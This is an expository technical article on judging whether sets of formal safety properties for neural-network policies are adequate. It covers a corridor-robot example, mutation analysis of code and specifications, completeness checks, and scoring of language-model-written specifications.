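# How to judge whether a set of formal safety properties for a learned policy is adequate

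## What it means for a set of safety properties to be adequate

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement in every case the requirement covers, whereas testing can show this only for the cases somebody tried. Over the past decade, researchers have extended it from ordinary programs to neural networks, including networks that control machines such as aircraft, cars and small robots. An engineer can prove that a controller meets every safety requirement on a list, yet the machine may still crash if the crash breaks none of those requirements. The engineer therefore also needs a way to judge whether the list is adequate.

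### Policies, properties and proofs

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), by Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, defines a policy as a function from what an agent observes to the action it takes next. In a learned policy, this function is a neural network whose weights are set by training. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network so that its actions earn more of a numerical reward. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained hundreds of such networks to steer the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. Each network takes nine numbers (seven laser distance readings, plus the angle and distance to the target) and picks one of three moves: forward, left or right. Because the rule connecting these numbers to the moves comes from training and not from a programmer,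 no one can check it by reading it.

What an engineer can do is state a property, which has a condition and a set of allowed outputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form:

x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

A safety property requires the network's output f(x) to lie in a region D_out whenever the input x lies in a region D_in. For example, one Turtlebot property applies when an obstacle is directly ahead and the sides are clear, and the allowed outputs are left and right. All the properties for one policy form its property set, or specification.

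A verifier is a program that takes the network and a property and searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the property's condition but produces a forbidden output. If it finds one, the property is false and the engineer has a concrete failure to examine. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input that meets the condition, including those never tested. Verification can give a very different picture from testing. Amir and colleagues kept only networks that had succeeded in at least 96% of their training runs, 780 in all, and the verifier found that 752 of them violated at least one of three properties about colliding on the next step.

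However, the proof covers only inputs that meet the property's condition. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti et al., 2025) gives an example for a drone boat near a coastline. When three of the network's inputs fall in certain low ranges and four others lie between 0.9 and 1, the network must not choose to go left. Outside those ranges, the property allows any action. The researchers wrote such properties by hand, around states in which the agent had acted unsafely during training. This is a sensible place to start, but it produces no properties for dangers that never came up in training.

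### Single decisions and whole runs

Each of these examples is an open-loop property, which restricts what the policy chooses now but not how that choice affects the environment. A closed-loop property concerns the policy and its environment running together over time, for instance that the robot never touches a wall. Under the closed-loop requirement in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), a system that starts from any state in a given set must stay outside the unsafe states at every later time. The survey adds that a policy can be robust at each individual step and still violate safety over a long run, because errors compound.

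Mazouni and colleagues note that most work on verifying neural networks looks at single calls to the network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) state in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that such open-loop analysis alone cannot justify the safety of the whole system. Their running example is a car with adaptive cruise control following another car in one lane. An open-loop property can mention the gap and the closing speed, since both are inputs to the controller, but the engineer needs a model of how the cars move to determine how small a gap is too small at a given speed.

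Some verifiers include the system's motion, but their guarantees usually cover only a bounded time, often seconds. The safety of a cruise control should not depend on the length of the trip. Engineers therefore have a strong practical reason to prove open-loop properties and hope that these together ensure a safe run.

### Weak, over-strong and vacuous specifications

The standard example of a faulty specification is one for a program that sorts a list. Suppose it requires only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. So does a program that is given 1, 6, 7, 2 and returns 1, 42, 100. The specification is too weak because it doesn't also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. *IronSpec*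 (Goldweber, Yu et al.) remarks that many newcomers to verification make this mistake.

If that clause instead required the output to equal the input, the specification would be too strong, because a correct sorting program would fail on every unsorted list. People tend to notice this kind of mistake, since the proof of a correct program fails and somebody has to find out why. A specification that is too weak can go unnoticed because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look again.

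A property is vacuous if it holds only because its condition can never arise or because its demand is always met. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes a related problem in learned policies. In a small grid world, the agent must reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it ever enters a square marked "act", later visit one marked "reset". Two routes of eight moves reach the goal safely, but only one passes through the marked squares. The other never enters "act", so it satisfies the reset rule trivially, and a report that both routes satisfy the specification leaves out this difference. The reset rule is still not vacuous within the property set, because a vacuous rule is one that no policy could violate, and this one excludes policies that enter "act" and never reset.

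Sorting has a complete specification, which Bollig (2026) writes for a network as a single formula in *Verification of Neural Networks*: the outputs are in order and are a permutation of the inputs. Nobody can write the equivalent for most tasks that people give to networks. Bollig gives the example of an animal classifier, where anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. A specification for a learned policy is therefore nearly always partial, and it should be judged by whether it is strong enough to keep the policy out of danger rather than by whether it is complete.

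### A definition

Fix a model of the environment, with a set I of allowed starts, a set U of unsafe states, and a rule T that gives the states T(s, a) that can follow when the policy takes action a in state s. (The formal definition of a neural feedback system in *Closing the Loop* (2026) has these parts too, along with allowed disturbances, a time step and a time horizon.) A property set is adequate when, for every policy that satisfies it, no path from an allowed start reaches an unsafe state. In symbols, a property set Φ is adequate if

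for every policy π that satisfies Φ, and every run s₀, s₁, s₂, … with s₀ ∈ I and sₜ₊₁ ∈ T(sₜ, π(sₜ)), no sₜ lies in U.

The definition ranges over all policies that satisfy Φ, and the one that somebody happened to train is a single member of that crowd.

A property set that contradicts itself counts as adequate because no policy satisfies it, and so no satisfying policy can cause harm. Proving that some actual policy satisfies the set rules out this case. A closed-loop property guaranteeing that the system never reaches an unsafe state from any allowed start is adequate on its own, by definition. If engineers could always prove such a property of the finished controller, they would hardly need the other properties. The adequacy of open-loop properties matters so much because they often cannot.

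Adequacy also depends on which states are defined as unsafe. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) identify a property and prove that, under their model of the body, any dosing function that satisfies it will never let the antibiotic vancomycin exceed a toxic concentration in a patient's blood. Too little vancomycin is also dangerous, because the infection may continue, but the unsafe states don't include under-dosing. A controller that gave every patient only a trace of the drug would satisfy the property, so the property is adequate against overdose but doesn't protect against under-treatment.

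### A robot in a corridor

A toy example illustrates the definition and is small enough that we can calculate any proposed score for property sets by hand. A robot moves along a corridor. Its position p runs from 0 to 8, and reaching 9 or more is a collision. Its speed v is 0, 1 or 2. At each step the policy chooses to brake, hold or accelerate, which changes v by −1, 0 or +1 within its limits, and then p increases by the new v. The robot starts at rest at p = 0.

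The trained policy brakes when p is at least 6 and otherwise accelerates. Property set A has two rules:

- never accelerate at p = 7 or p = 8;
- always brake at p = 8.

The trained policy satisfies both, since it brakes at 7 and at 8. A rival policy that holds instead of braking at p = 7, but is otherwise identical, also satisfies property set A. The two runs, written as pairs (p, v), are as follows.

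| State | Trained policy | Rival policy |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | accelerate, to (1,1) | accelerate, to (1,1) |
| (1,1) | accelerate, to (3,2) | accelerate, to (3,2) |
| (3,2) | accelerate, to (5,2) | accelerate, to (5,2) |
| (5,2) | accelerate, to (7,2) | accelerate, to (7,2) |
| (7,2) | brake, to (8,1) | hold, and collide at 9 |
| (8,1) | brake, to (8,0), at rest | |

So property set A is inadequate, even though both rules look reasonable. Neither rule accounts for speed, which determines whether the robot can stop. At the maximum speed of 2, the ban on accelerating at p = 7 has no effect, because holding speed carries the robot as far as accelerating would. The requirement to brake at p = 8 can come too late, since a robot that arrives there at speed 2 slows only to speed 1 and still reaches 9.

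The corridor has 27 states, each a combination of position and speed, and about 84 billion different policies satisfy property set A. We can check them all together by letting the robot take any permitted action in each state and seeing whether some sequence of these actions ends in a collision. If one does, some policy that satisfies A follows that sequence. With 27 states, this check takes a few minutes by hand. For a real controller with continuous inputs and uncertain physics, it can be infeasible, and much of the disagreement about how to judge property sets comes from that.

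### Three questions behind the word "safe"

When someone calls a policy "verified safe", they may mean that the policy is safe, that the property set is strong enough, or that the model is right. People often merge these three claims.

The corridor robot's trained policy is safe in the model, because its only possible run from its start ends at rest at p = 8. But the property set is not strong enough, as the rival shows. Neither result establishes whether the real corridor behaves like the model. If the floor is wet and a brake command at (7,2) sometimes fails to slow the robot, the trained policy can collide too, even though every proof about it is still correct.

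A safe policy can also violate an adequate property set. The single rule "always brake" is adequate because a robot that only brakes never leaves p = 0. The trained policy breaks this rule on its first move but is still safe. Such a rule is over-strong. A robot that follows it goes nowhere, but adequacy alone does not require a policy to be useful.

The environment model deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Marzari and colleagues observe in their survey that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, whereas deployed systems face disturbances and changing conditions. Sirman and colleagues treat the body as one uniform volume to keep the problem tractable, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist. They also warn that a bug in the solver that checks their network could invalidate the proof. The trusted base of a proof is everything it takes for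 granted, including the environment model, the solver and the specification.

### Behaviour that no property covers

The rival policy matters even though nobody trained it or plans to deploy it, and even though the policy in the robot brakes in time. The proof gives no evidence about the robot's behaviour in situations the property set leaves open. This gap doesn't matter if the robot's policy is known to be safe in some other way, such as by tracing its only run, and stays fixed. Usually, though, the engineer's only other evidence is a record of good behaviour in tests, and 752 of the 780 Turtlebot networks had excellent test records.

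A policy can also lose a property with further training. Amir and colleagues trained networks with three algorithms, using 52 random seeds for each, and kept five versions per seed with different amounts of training. They checked two properties about a robot spinning on the spot forever, and looked for cases where a property held in one version and failed in a later one. They found 21 such losses with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and 1 with PPO, though every version had met the 96% standard. Verification could reveal these losses because someone had stated the properties, but it would not reveal the loss of a property nobody had stated. For example, if the corridor robot were retrained with a small penalty for braking, it might well learn to hold at p = 7, and the new policy would still satisfy property set A.

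Specifications for ordinary software can have the same weakness. Goldweber and colleagues, who build checks for missing properties, found five weak specifications in three verified open-source projects where the code appeared correct. They confirmed each case by writing deliberately bad code and rerunning the proof, which still passed. The specification for one project, an Amazon Web Services encryption library, would have accepted an encryption routine that returned a single zero byte for every message.

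## The view that deliberate faults expose missing properties

An engineer can test a specification by deliberately writing bad code and rerunning the proof. Mutation analysis automates this test and can repeat it thousands of times. It began in the 1970s as a way to judge test suites. Engineers planted small faults in a program and counted how many made at least one test fail. By replacing the tests with a verifier, engineers can judge a set of properties in the same way.

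### Reading a surviving mutant

The procedure starts from a system that satisfies all its properties. A tool makes a mutant, which is a copy with one small change, and runs the verifier on it. If any property fails, the property set rejects the mutant. If every property still holds, the mutant survives, and no property constrains whatever it does differently from the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants rejected.

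In the corridor, a mutant is any policy that differs from the trained one in a single state. One mutant holds its speed at (8,1) instead of braking. Property set A rejects it because A requires braking at p = 8. Another mutant holds its speed at (7,2). It satisfies both rules of A, so it survives, but it hits the wall just as the rival policy did. An engineer who sees this mutant can tell at once that A needs a rule to brake at p = 7.

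If even one deliberately faulty policy satisfies every property and still reaches an unsafe state, the property set is inadequate. The best argument for the method is that it can show this without anyone having anticipated the danger, which people who write properties by hand often fail to do. The faulty policy also gives the engineer a concrete example to work from, whereas rereading a specification shows only the properties already in it.

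### Small faults, large faults and changes that make no difference

A tool can try only a tiny fraction of all possible changes, so mutation analysis depends on two assumptions. The first is that real faults are small, because competent programmers write programs that are nearly right. The second, called the coupling effect, is that a test suite that catches all the small faults will also catch most of the large ones. Ji and Xu, in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, cite experimental and theoretical support for the coupling effect in software testing, but their own results on specifications are mixed.

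The corridor shows how coupling can fail. Suppose the engineer adds the missing rule, so that the robot must always brake at p = 7 and p = 8. Following each run shows that every mutant with one changed state that satisfies the new set is now harmless. The set is still inadequate, because it permits a policy with two changes, which holds at both (1,1) and (6,2). This policy goes from (0,0) to (1,1), (2,1), (4,2), (6,2) and (8,2), brakes there as the rules require, and reaches 9. Neither change is harmful alone, since the first only makes the robot stop at p = 7 and the second concerns a state that the trained policy never visits. An engineer who tried only single changes would therefore find and repair the first gap but miss this one.

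Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original policy. At (3,2), for example, the robot is already at its top speed, so a policy that holds its speed there moves exactly as one that accelerates. No property of the robot's motion could distinguish the two. These equivalent mutants lower the score without revealing a missing property, so engineers try to remove them before computing it. No algorithm can decide for all programs whether two of them behave alike, so people have to do much of this sorting.

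Ji and Xu found a real case in a payment program. The code sets a remaining balance to zero if the amount withdrawn is at least the balance, and otherwise subtracts the amount from the balance. Their tool changed "at least" to "more than". When the two are equal, the subtraction gives zero anyway, so the change has no effect.

### Circuits and chips

Hardware engineers applied the idea to specifications before most software engineers did. They usually verify designs with a model checker, which examines every reachable state of a finite system. *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, 2001) defines a small change to a circuit as flipping the value of one binary signal q in one state s. If the original circuit satisfies a specification and the changed circuit violates it, the specification covers s with respect to q. If the changed circuit still satisfies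 the specification, the original result did not depend on the value of q in s.

If q only reports something to the outside, flipping it in s changes what an observer sees in that one state. The flip has a larger effect if q helps determine what the circuit does next, because every transition that led to s now leads to the state that differs from s only in q. Chockler and colleagues also define a coarser change, in which a control signal is stuck at 0 or at 1 everywhere.

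The method excludes input signals because the environment sets them and the circuit has to cope with every value. The same rule makes sense for a policy, so the deliberate faults should change the robot's choices but not the corridor or the sensors.

Chockler and colleagues rejected a stricter criterion from earlier work, under which a circuit passes only if its behaviour matches everything the specification allows, because they wanted specifications to be much more abstract than the circuits that implement them. They also pointed out that low coverage can mean either that the specification lacks a property or that the circuit contains unnecessary parts.

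A vacuity check is closely related to a coverage check, but it alters the specification instead of the system. For example, the property "every request eventually receives a grant" holds vacuously in a circuit that never issues a request. To detect this, one can replace "receives a grant" with "receives nothing". If the property still holds, that half of it did not affect the result. In both checks, the warning sign is a proof that still succeeds after the change. Kupferman discussed the two together in 2006 as sanity checks to run after a successful proof.

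Busch's *An Efficient Methodology for Mutation-Coverage-Collection of Formal-Property-Checking* describes how the chip maker Infineon routinely uses mutation analysis when approving a design. A commercial tool inserts faults that can each be switched on in the hardware description, and a property checker then looks for properties that fail when a fault is on. Approval requires the properties to detect every fault in code that is reachable and not redundant. Engineers may grant an exception only after analysing the risk of that particular fault. Infineon makes chips for cars, where the international safety standard ISO 26262 applies.

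The main problem is computing time. The switches and the faulty logic enlarge the design, which slows every proof, and the number of proofs grows with the number of faults. Busch reports that designs with tens of thousands of faults and several hundred properties take from days to a few weeks, even after much tuning. To save time, the engineers let the checker switch on any one fault from the whole remaining set, rather than testing a property against each fault in turn. If the property still holds, it cannot detect any of those faults, and the engineers can set it aside for the rest of that series. When a design changes late, they first try the pairs of property and fault that worked on the previous version.

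Busch states that even 100% coverage of this kind does not guarantee that the chip behaves as intended, because such coverage measures the properties against the code. Every fault is a change to the design as written, so if that design omits a safeguard, no mutant of it will show that the safeguard is missing.

### Mutating the specification instead

People long checked software specifications by reading them carefully, which is how Fonseca and colleagues found specification errors in verified distributed systems in 2017. Goldweber and colleagues built IronSpec (2024) to make the search more systematic. It works on programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write the specification alongside the code and a verifier checks one against the other. A Dafny specification consists mainly of preconditions, which a method's input must satisfy, and postconditions, which its output must satisfy.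 IronSpec has three parts, only one of which uses mutation.

The simplest is a sanity checker, about 300 lines of code, which reads the specification without running the verifier. It raises a high-severity flag if no postcondition mentions any input, or if no postcondition restricts any output. The weak sorting specification meets the first condition. The checker raises a medium flag if the postconditions restrict only part of the output, and a low flag if they depend on only part of the input.

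The engineer next writes small proofs about the specification. For the sorting program, one such proof is that the specification rejects the output 42, 500 for the input 42, 1, 500. If the verifier cannot prove this, the engineer asks it to prove that the specification accepts the bad output. If that proof succeeds, it confirms the error in the specification. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of these proofs for five small specifications of their own. Only 21 needed extra help for the verifier, on average less than two lines each.

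The mutation part leaves the code alone and changes the specification, for instance by turning "less than or equal" into "less than". Each mutant then passes through three filters:

1. IronSpec discards a changed postcondition if the original already implies it. Such a mutant is equivalent or weaker, so the code is bound to satisfy it and nobody learns anything. For preconditions the test runs the other way.
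2. It discards mutants that have become vacuous.
3. It reruns the whole proof with the mutant in place of the original and discards the mutant if the proof fails.

A surviving mutant requires something that the original specification does not, and the existing code already meets that requirement. The original specification therefore allows behaviour that the code happens to avoid. IronSpec then sorts the surviving mutants by logical strength and shows the engineer only the strongest in each group.

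Specifications are more practical to mutate than code because they are shorter and a verifier can often decide whether one formula implies another. The first filter depends on this check, which is much harder to do for two pieces of code.

Goldweber and colleagues tried all three parts on six real, verified, open-source systems and found ten errors, which the systems' developers confirmed.

| System | What it does | Errors | What gave the first hint |
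|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat | solves logical formulas | 2 | sanity checker |
| Eth2.0 | specifies part of the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | sanity checker |
| AWS Encryption SDK | encrypts and decrypts data | 2 | sanity checker |
| QBFT | lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain | 3 | hand-written tests |
| Distributed Validator | shares one Ethereum validator's duties among several computers | 1 | mutation |
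| daisy-nfsd | serves files over a network | 1 | mutation |

The technique that requires the fewest resources, which plants no faults, thus found half of the errors. Only one of those five errors raised a high-severity flag. The other four raised medium-severity flags and took less than an hour each to track down. In all four, the method returned a record with many fields, and the postconditions covered only some of them.

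The QBFT errors are the most instructive for anyone who relies on a model of the environment. This protocol has to work even if some of the computers are malicious, so its specification describes what an attacker can do. The description was too strict in one place, because it let an attacker copy other computers' signed approvals from only some types of message. It was too loose in another, because it let the attacker use approvals from honest computers that the attacker had never received. A third error let even an honest computer propose a block that already carried a full set of approvals. These errors cancelled out and the proof passed. When the researchers corrected only the first, the proof failed, and they constructed a run in which the protocol broke its safety guarantee.

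The two errors that mutation found were in similar places. In the Distributed Validator, surviving mutants showed that the description of the attacker was too vague about which statements an attacker could create. In daisy-nfsd, the specification would have accepted a file server that answered every request with an error message. Mutating the central safety properties of QBFT and the Distributed Validator produced no survivors. The weak points were in the surrounding assumptions, which are part of the trusted base.

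The method took moderate effort. Mutating the description of the attacker in the Distributed Validator took 191 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers. The daisy-nfsd runs took less than five minutes each, although someone then needed an hour or two to understand the result. Because the method compares the specification with the code, there may be no survivor to find if the programmer made the same mistake in both.

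### Who decides whether a survivor matters

A specification should leave some choices open. A specification of sorted output should accept any sorting algorithm, and a robot may be free to stop at p = 6 or at p = 8. Critics of mutation analysis can therefore argue that a surviving mutant shows only that the specification permits something the code does not do, which is true of nearly every good specification. Someone still has to decide whether the specification should have ruled out that behavior, and that person will stop checking carefully if most survivors are harmless.

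The IronSpec results give this objection some support. In the six real systems, 13 of the 25 survivors were false alarms, about half of the warnings a working engineer would have seen. The overall rate that Goldweber and colleagues report is lower, 13 of 61, because it includes survivors from specifications with errors planted for the experiment. Most of the false alarms concerned the QBFT attacker, where a stricter description is always easier to satisfy. Several of these were still useful because they showed that the proof would succeed with no attacker in the system, which made the researchers suspicious of that part of the specification.

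Ji and Xu designed their tool, FAST, with the same objection in mind. It mutates the code and uses the project's ordinary test suite to interpret the mutants that still satisfy the specification. This relies on programmers, testers and specification writers working from the same requirements but usually making different mistakes. If a mutant satisfies the specification but fails a test, someone intended to forbid that behaviour and the specification omits it. If the mutant also passes tests that exercise the changed behaviour, that behaviour was probably meant to be allowed. If no test exercises the change, FAST refers the case to a person.

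They first applied it to the payment contract of Diem, a digital currency project. The contract had 404 places where a mutation was possible, few enough to try them all. Sixteen mutants survived verification. Thirteen revealed omissions in the specification, which the developers repaired, and the other three were harmless. In one of the thirteen, the mutant no longer increased an account's sequence number after a transaction. Increasing that number stops an attacker from submitting the same payment twice. The specification did not cover this, but a unit test did.

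Some harmless faults change only ordinary details that the specification was meant to leave open. In one case, the specification required the product of a price and a quantity to be zero, and the code set both to zero. Changing either one to 1 left the product at zero, and nobody had any reason to forbid that.

The second target was s2n, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It has 6,772 places to mutate and its proofs take tens of minutes, so FAST could not try every mutation. Instead, it repeatedly mutated its own mutants, favouring those that caused fewer verification errors than their parents, or errors it had not seen before. After 72 hours it had 348 survivors. Ji and Xu examined 22 of them and judged that 21 revealed gaps in the specification. However, they had chosen mainly mutants that failed tests, so this proportion is weak evidence about the other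 326.

The tests settled 10 of the 16 Diem cases and 16 of the 22 s2n cases without human help, but their usefulness depends on their quality. One s2n mutant would have crashed the program by dereferencing a null pointer, yet it passed both the proof and the tests because neither checked that pointer's value.

Ji and Xu's mixed evidence on coupling also comes from these two projects. In Diem, they tried all pairs of changes and learned nothing new. In s2n, nine survivors combined changes at several places. One of these used two changes to disable a check that a block of memory was valid before the program erased it. Each change failed verification alone, but the two passed together. Ji and Xu expect such combinations to matter more as programs grow.

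In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) ran a larger experiment without a referee, mutating the code of 794 Dafny programs. They borrowed 30 kinds of change from tools for other languages. To meet the first assumption, that mutants should look like real mistakes, they also read 1,475 likely bug fixes in public Dafny projects and derived ten more kinds, such as swapping two arguments or using the wrong field of a record. The 40 kinds of change produced 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification rejected 82% of its valid mutants, and it rejected the new kinds less often than the borrowed ones.

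More than 30,000 mutants survived, 11,035 of them in methods with postconditions. That was too many to read, so Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and reviewed the 284 of these 11,035 mutants that they contained, which took one person eight hours. They judged 157 equivalent to the original program and could not decide about 50. Together, the other 77 exposed only five weak specifications. One of these, for a method that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the value, so a method that did nothing would have passed.

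Finding five weak specifications in about 1,200 lines of verified code is a good result for eight hours. But more than half of the surviving mutants were equivalent mutants, and Amaral and colleagues recommend running the tool on new code as it is written, when there are few survivors to judge at a time. The score alone can also mislead, because their average of 82% sounds reassuring even though any one of the remaining mutants may expose an important gap in a specification.

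With a model of the environment, an engineer can judge surviving mutants better than with a test suite. The engineer can run each one in the model and see whether it reaches an unsafe state. In the corridor, this separates the mutant that hits the wall from one that brakes early at (5,2) and stops at p = 6. The engineer doesn't have to guess what the specification's author intended, because the definition of adequacy already specifies the unsafe states. However, this method only sorts the mutants that somebody tried, and any error in the model carries over to the results.

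### Scoring specifications that machines write

Language models now write many formal specifications, and passing a verifier is weak evidence that a specification is good, because the postcondition "true" passes for every program. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberate errors as a training signal to discourage such trivial specifications. The method runs a program on a chosen input, records the output, and replaces it with wrong ones, which a good specification should reject.

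For example, a method might return the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the correct output is 5, and three tests use the wrong outputs 14, 100 and 3. A fourth test pairs the empty array with the wrong output 99. A specification that covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects only the 3. If it also requires the result to be in the array, it rejects 14 and 100 as well, but still accepts 99. During training, a model earns up to half of its reward from the share of wrong outputs that its specification rejects, and the rest for producing code that compiles and passes the verifier.

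Huang and colleagues compared their largest model with the same model before this training, using 232 programs from programming contests. Given eight attempts per program, the trained model produced a specification that passed the verifier for 16.8% of the programs, up from 11.2%, and its rejection rate rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. A smaller model trained without the reward for passing verification rejected more wrong outputs than the normally trained version, but fewer of its specifications were true of the program. The rejection rate can therefore mislead, because a specification that rejects every output, including the correct one, would get a perfect score.

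Huang and colleagues define a good specification as one that fits the program. If the program contains a mistake, a specification that rejects every output except the program's will require that mistake. They acknowledge that a perfect score on a finite set of wrong outputs proves nothing about untested outputs.

A further experiment suggests that a specification can score well and still be far from a settled reading of the requirements. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, gave 96 descriptions of clinical trials to pairs of language models. One model turned the numerical conditions for taking part, such as age limits, into a Dafny specification. The other read the same text separately and wrote code, and the verifier checked whether the two agreed. When the same model did both tasks, the code and specification agreed on 59% of the documents that allowed a comparison. For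 three other pairings, the figures were 53%, 34% and 14%.

Maji then mutated the specifications on which the models had agreed. Nearly all passed (54 of 54 for the first pairing, and 43 of 44, 33 of 33 and 12 of 13 for the others). One of the two failures was a specification that no patient could satisfy, so catching it was a real success for the method. The other came from a model that had called its partner's specification instead of writing its own logic.

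In an earlier version of the experiment, both models received the same list of conditions, already extracted from the text. Verification succeeded at once for 50 of 52 documents, and the specifications rejected every mutant. If the list was wrong, both models would have copied the error and every check would still have passed. Maji did not mutate the specifications on which the models disagreed, so their scores are unknown. But mutation compares a specification with altered copies of itself or of the code, not with the text the specification came from.

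### From code to a trained network

Most of this evidence comes from code that people wrote, and several steps need to change for a neural network. Swapping "less than" for "less than or equal" has no direct equivalent in a network's thousands or millions of weights, and changing one weight slightly may alter no decisions or shift many by a little. The assumption about competent programmers is also harder to justify, since no programmer chose the weights. When a policy misbehaves, the cause is more likely to be a badly designed reward or a situation that training never included, and the effect can spread over a region of inputs.

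One remedy is to mutate the training, for instance by changing the reward or leaving out some situations, and then to verify the resulting network. Each mutant requires a training run as well as a proof. The hundreds of differently trained Turtlebot networks already form a population of this kind. Experiments are needed to determine whether such mutants resemble the faults that learned systems really have.

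Mutating a network's properties, as IronSpec does for code, is easier than mutating the network itself. For the Turtlebot rule about an obstacle straight ahead, a tool could widen the condition a little, or allow only a left turn, and rerun the verifier. But conditions on a network's inputs are usually ranges of real numbers. A property that holds for an input between 0.9 and 1 may well still hold if the range starts at 0.89 or 0.889. An engineer could collect any number of variants that still hold without learning anything about safety, so the size of each change has to be based on knowledge of the machine, such as its stopping distance.

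An engineer can also mutate the behaviour directly by overriding the network's choice in some region of inputs. For open-loop properties, a changed decision survives exactly when every property that applies to that input allows the new action, so any change survives where no property applies. The engineer can check this without rerunning the verifier on the network or knowing what the network does elsewhere, because the answer depends only on which inputs the properties cover and which actions they allow.

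## The view that gaps in the property set can be found and counted directly

A completeness check searches for every situation in which the property set allows more than one output. It uses only the properties, so the engineer does not need to plant changed decisions in the policy and see which ones survive. In the corridor, property set A fixes the action in only three of the 27 states, those at p = 8, where the robot must brake. It allows two actions at p = 7 and all three everywhere else. The engineer can list these other 24 states without having thought of the rival policy, and the list includes (7,2), where that policy hits the wall.

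Huang and colleagues point out that ordinary verification shows only that a program's behaviours lie within those its specification allows. A completeness check tests whether the specification also allows behaviours the program doesn't have. Mutation analysis tests this too, but only on a sample of changes. In the corridor, testing single changes missed the policy that crashes by holding its speed at both (1,1) and (6,2), whereas a completeness check lists both states as open.

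Expert review is a poor substitute for a completeness check. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" but that automated measures showed to be incomplete. IronSpec's sanity checker finds outputs that no postcondition restricts, but a completeness check can also find an output that the properties leave unrestricted in only one situation.

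### Comparing two copies of the properties

*A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (Claessen, 2007) presents a completeness check for digital circuits. The check looks for "forgotten cases", in which the property list leaves an output unconstrained at some moment.

A tool turns the whole list of properties into a checker, a small circuit that reads a record of inputs and outputs over time and produces a 1 if every property holds. It then makes a second copy of the checker that shares every signal with the first except the output under examination. A solver searches for a record on which both copies produce a 1 even though that output differs between them at exactly one moment. If the solver finds one, the properties allow either value at that moment. In the corridor, both copies would receive the state (7,2), one with the action "brake" and the other with "hold". Both would produce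 a 1, so A does not determine the action there.

The check never uses the design, so engineers can run it before a design exists. This is attractive for learned policies because the network is usually the hardest part for verifiers to handle. However, when the check finds a forgotten case, it doesn't show what the system does in that case.

Claessen also expected engineers to leave some outputs unconstrained on purpose. For example, a memory's output may not matter while nothing is reading from it. Engineers can therefore annotate the properties to mark where the freedom is intended, which distinguishes those cases from the ones they forgot.

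Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecAgent*, apply a similar idea to C programs, for which language models write the preconditions and postconditions. Their tool calls a function f twice with the same argument and asks a verifier to prove that the results are equal:

m := f(x), n := f(x), assert m = n

The verifier uses only the specification, not the function's code, so even for a deterministic function it can prove the two results equal only if the specification determines them. The weak sorting specification fails this test because it allows one call to return an empty list and the other to return 1, 42, 100. Ma and colleagues then give the failed proof and any counterexample to a language model, which uses them to suggest a stronger specification. A failed proof suggests a gap but doesn't confirm one, since verifiers sometimes fail to prove true statements. The test also covers only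 the value a function returns, though a C function can change other parts of memory.

The search can be more direct if the engineer knows the right answer for some inputs. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) assumes that the intended output in each test case is the only correct one, then looks for a different output that the specification also accepts. This covers only the inputs in the tests, whereas comparing two copies covers all inputs and needs no right answers.

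However, comparing copies cannot detect contradictions. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) calls a step with two or more permitted results a fork, and a step with none a gap. Two properties that contradict each other in some state create such a gap. Neither copy permits any action there, so the solver finds no disagreement, and the state looks as well specified as one with a single permitted action. This is another reason to prove that at least one policy satisfies the whole set.

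### A switch on the output

Große, Kühne and Drechsler (2007), in *Estimating Functional Coverage in Bounded Model Checking*, developed a version that does use the design. Bounded model checking unrolls a circuit over a fixed number of time steps and gives the result to a solver. The engineer starts with properties that the circuit provably satisfies. For each output, a tool inserts a switch that passes on the real value when it is off and the opposite value when it is on. (An output with several bits gets one switch per bit.) The verifier then tries to prove that

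all properties about this output hold, and the switch is off at times 0, …, t − 1 ⟹ the switch is off at time t

where t is the latest time at which those properties constrain the output. If the proof succeeds, turning the switch on at time t would always violate some property, so the properties fix the output. If it fails, the counterexample is a situation in which a wrong output violates nothing.

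Their simplest example is a memory that stores one bit. It has a data input and a write-enable input. When write-enable is 1, the memory stores the data. When it is 0, the memory keeps what it has. Suppose the engineer has proved one property:

- if write-enable is 1, the next output equals the current data.

The completeness check fails. In the counterexample, write-enable is 0 and the switch comes on at the next step, so the stored bit appears to change although nobody wrote to it. The property still holds because its condition does not arise. The engineer then adds another property:

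- if write-enable is 0, the next output equals the current output.

Now the check succeeds. However, it assumes that the output was right at every earlier step, so it takes the previous value as given. The two properties do not determine which bit the memory holds before the first write, and the check does not report this gap.

Große and colleagues next tried the method on a 16-bit processor with 32 instructions. They had already verified properties for each of its seven modules, and they generated 50 checks.

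| Module | Checks | Forgotten cases | Deliberate gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control unit | 19 | yes, closed with two new properties | yes |
| Arithmetic logic unit | 17 | yes, closed with one new property | none |
| Register bank | 4 | none | none |
| Stack pointer | 3 | none | yes |
| Program counter | 3 | none | yes |
| Data memory | 2 | none | none |
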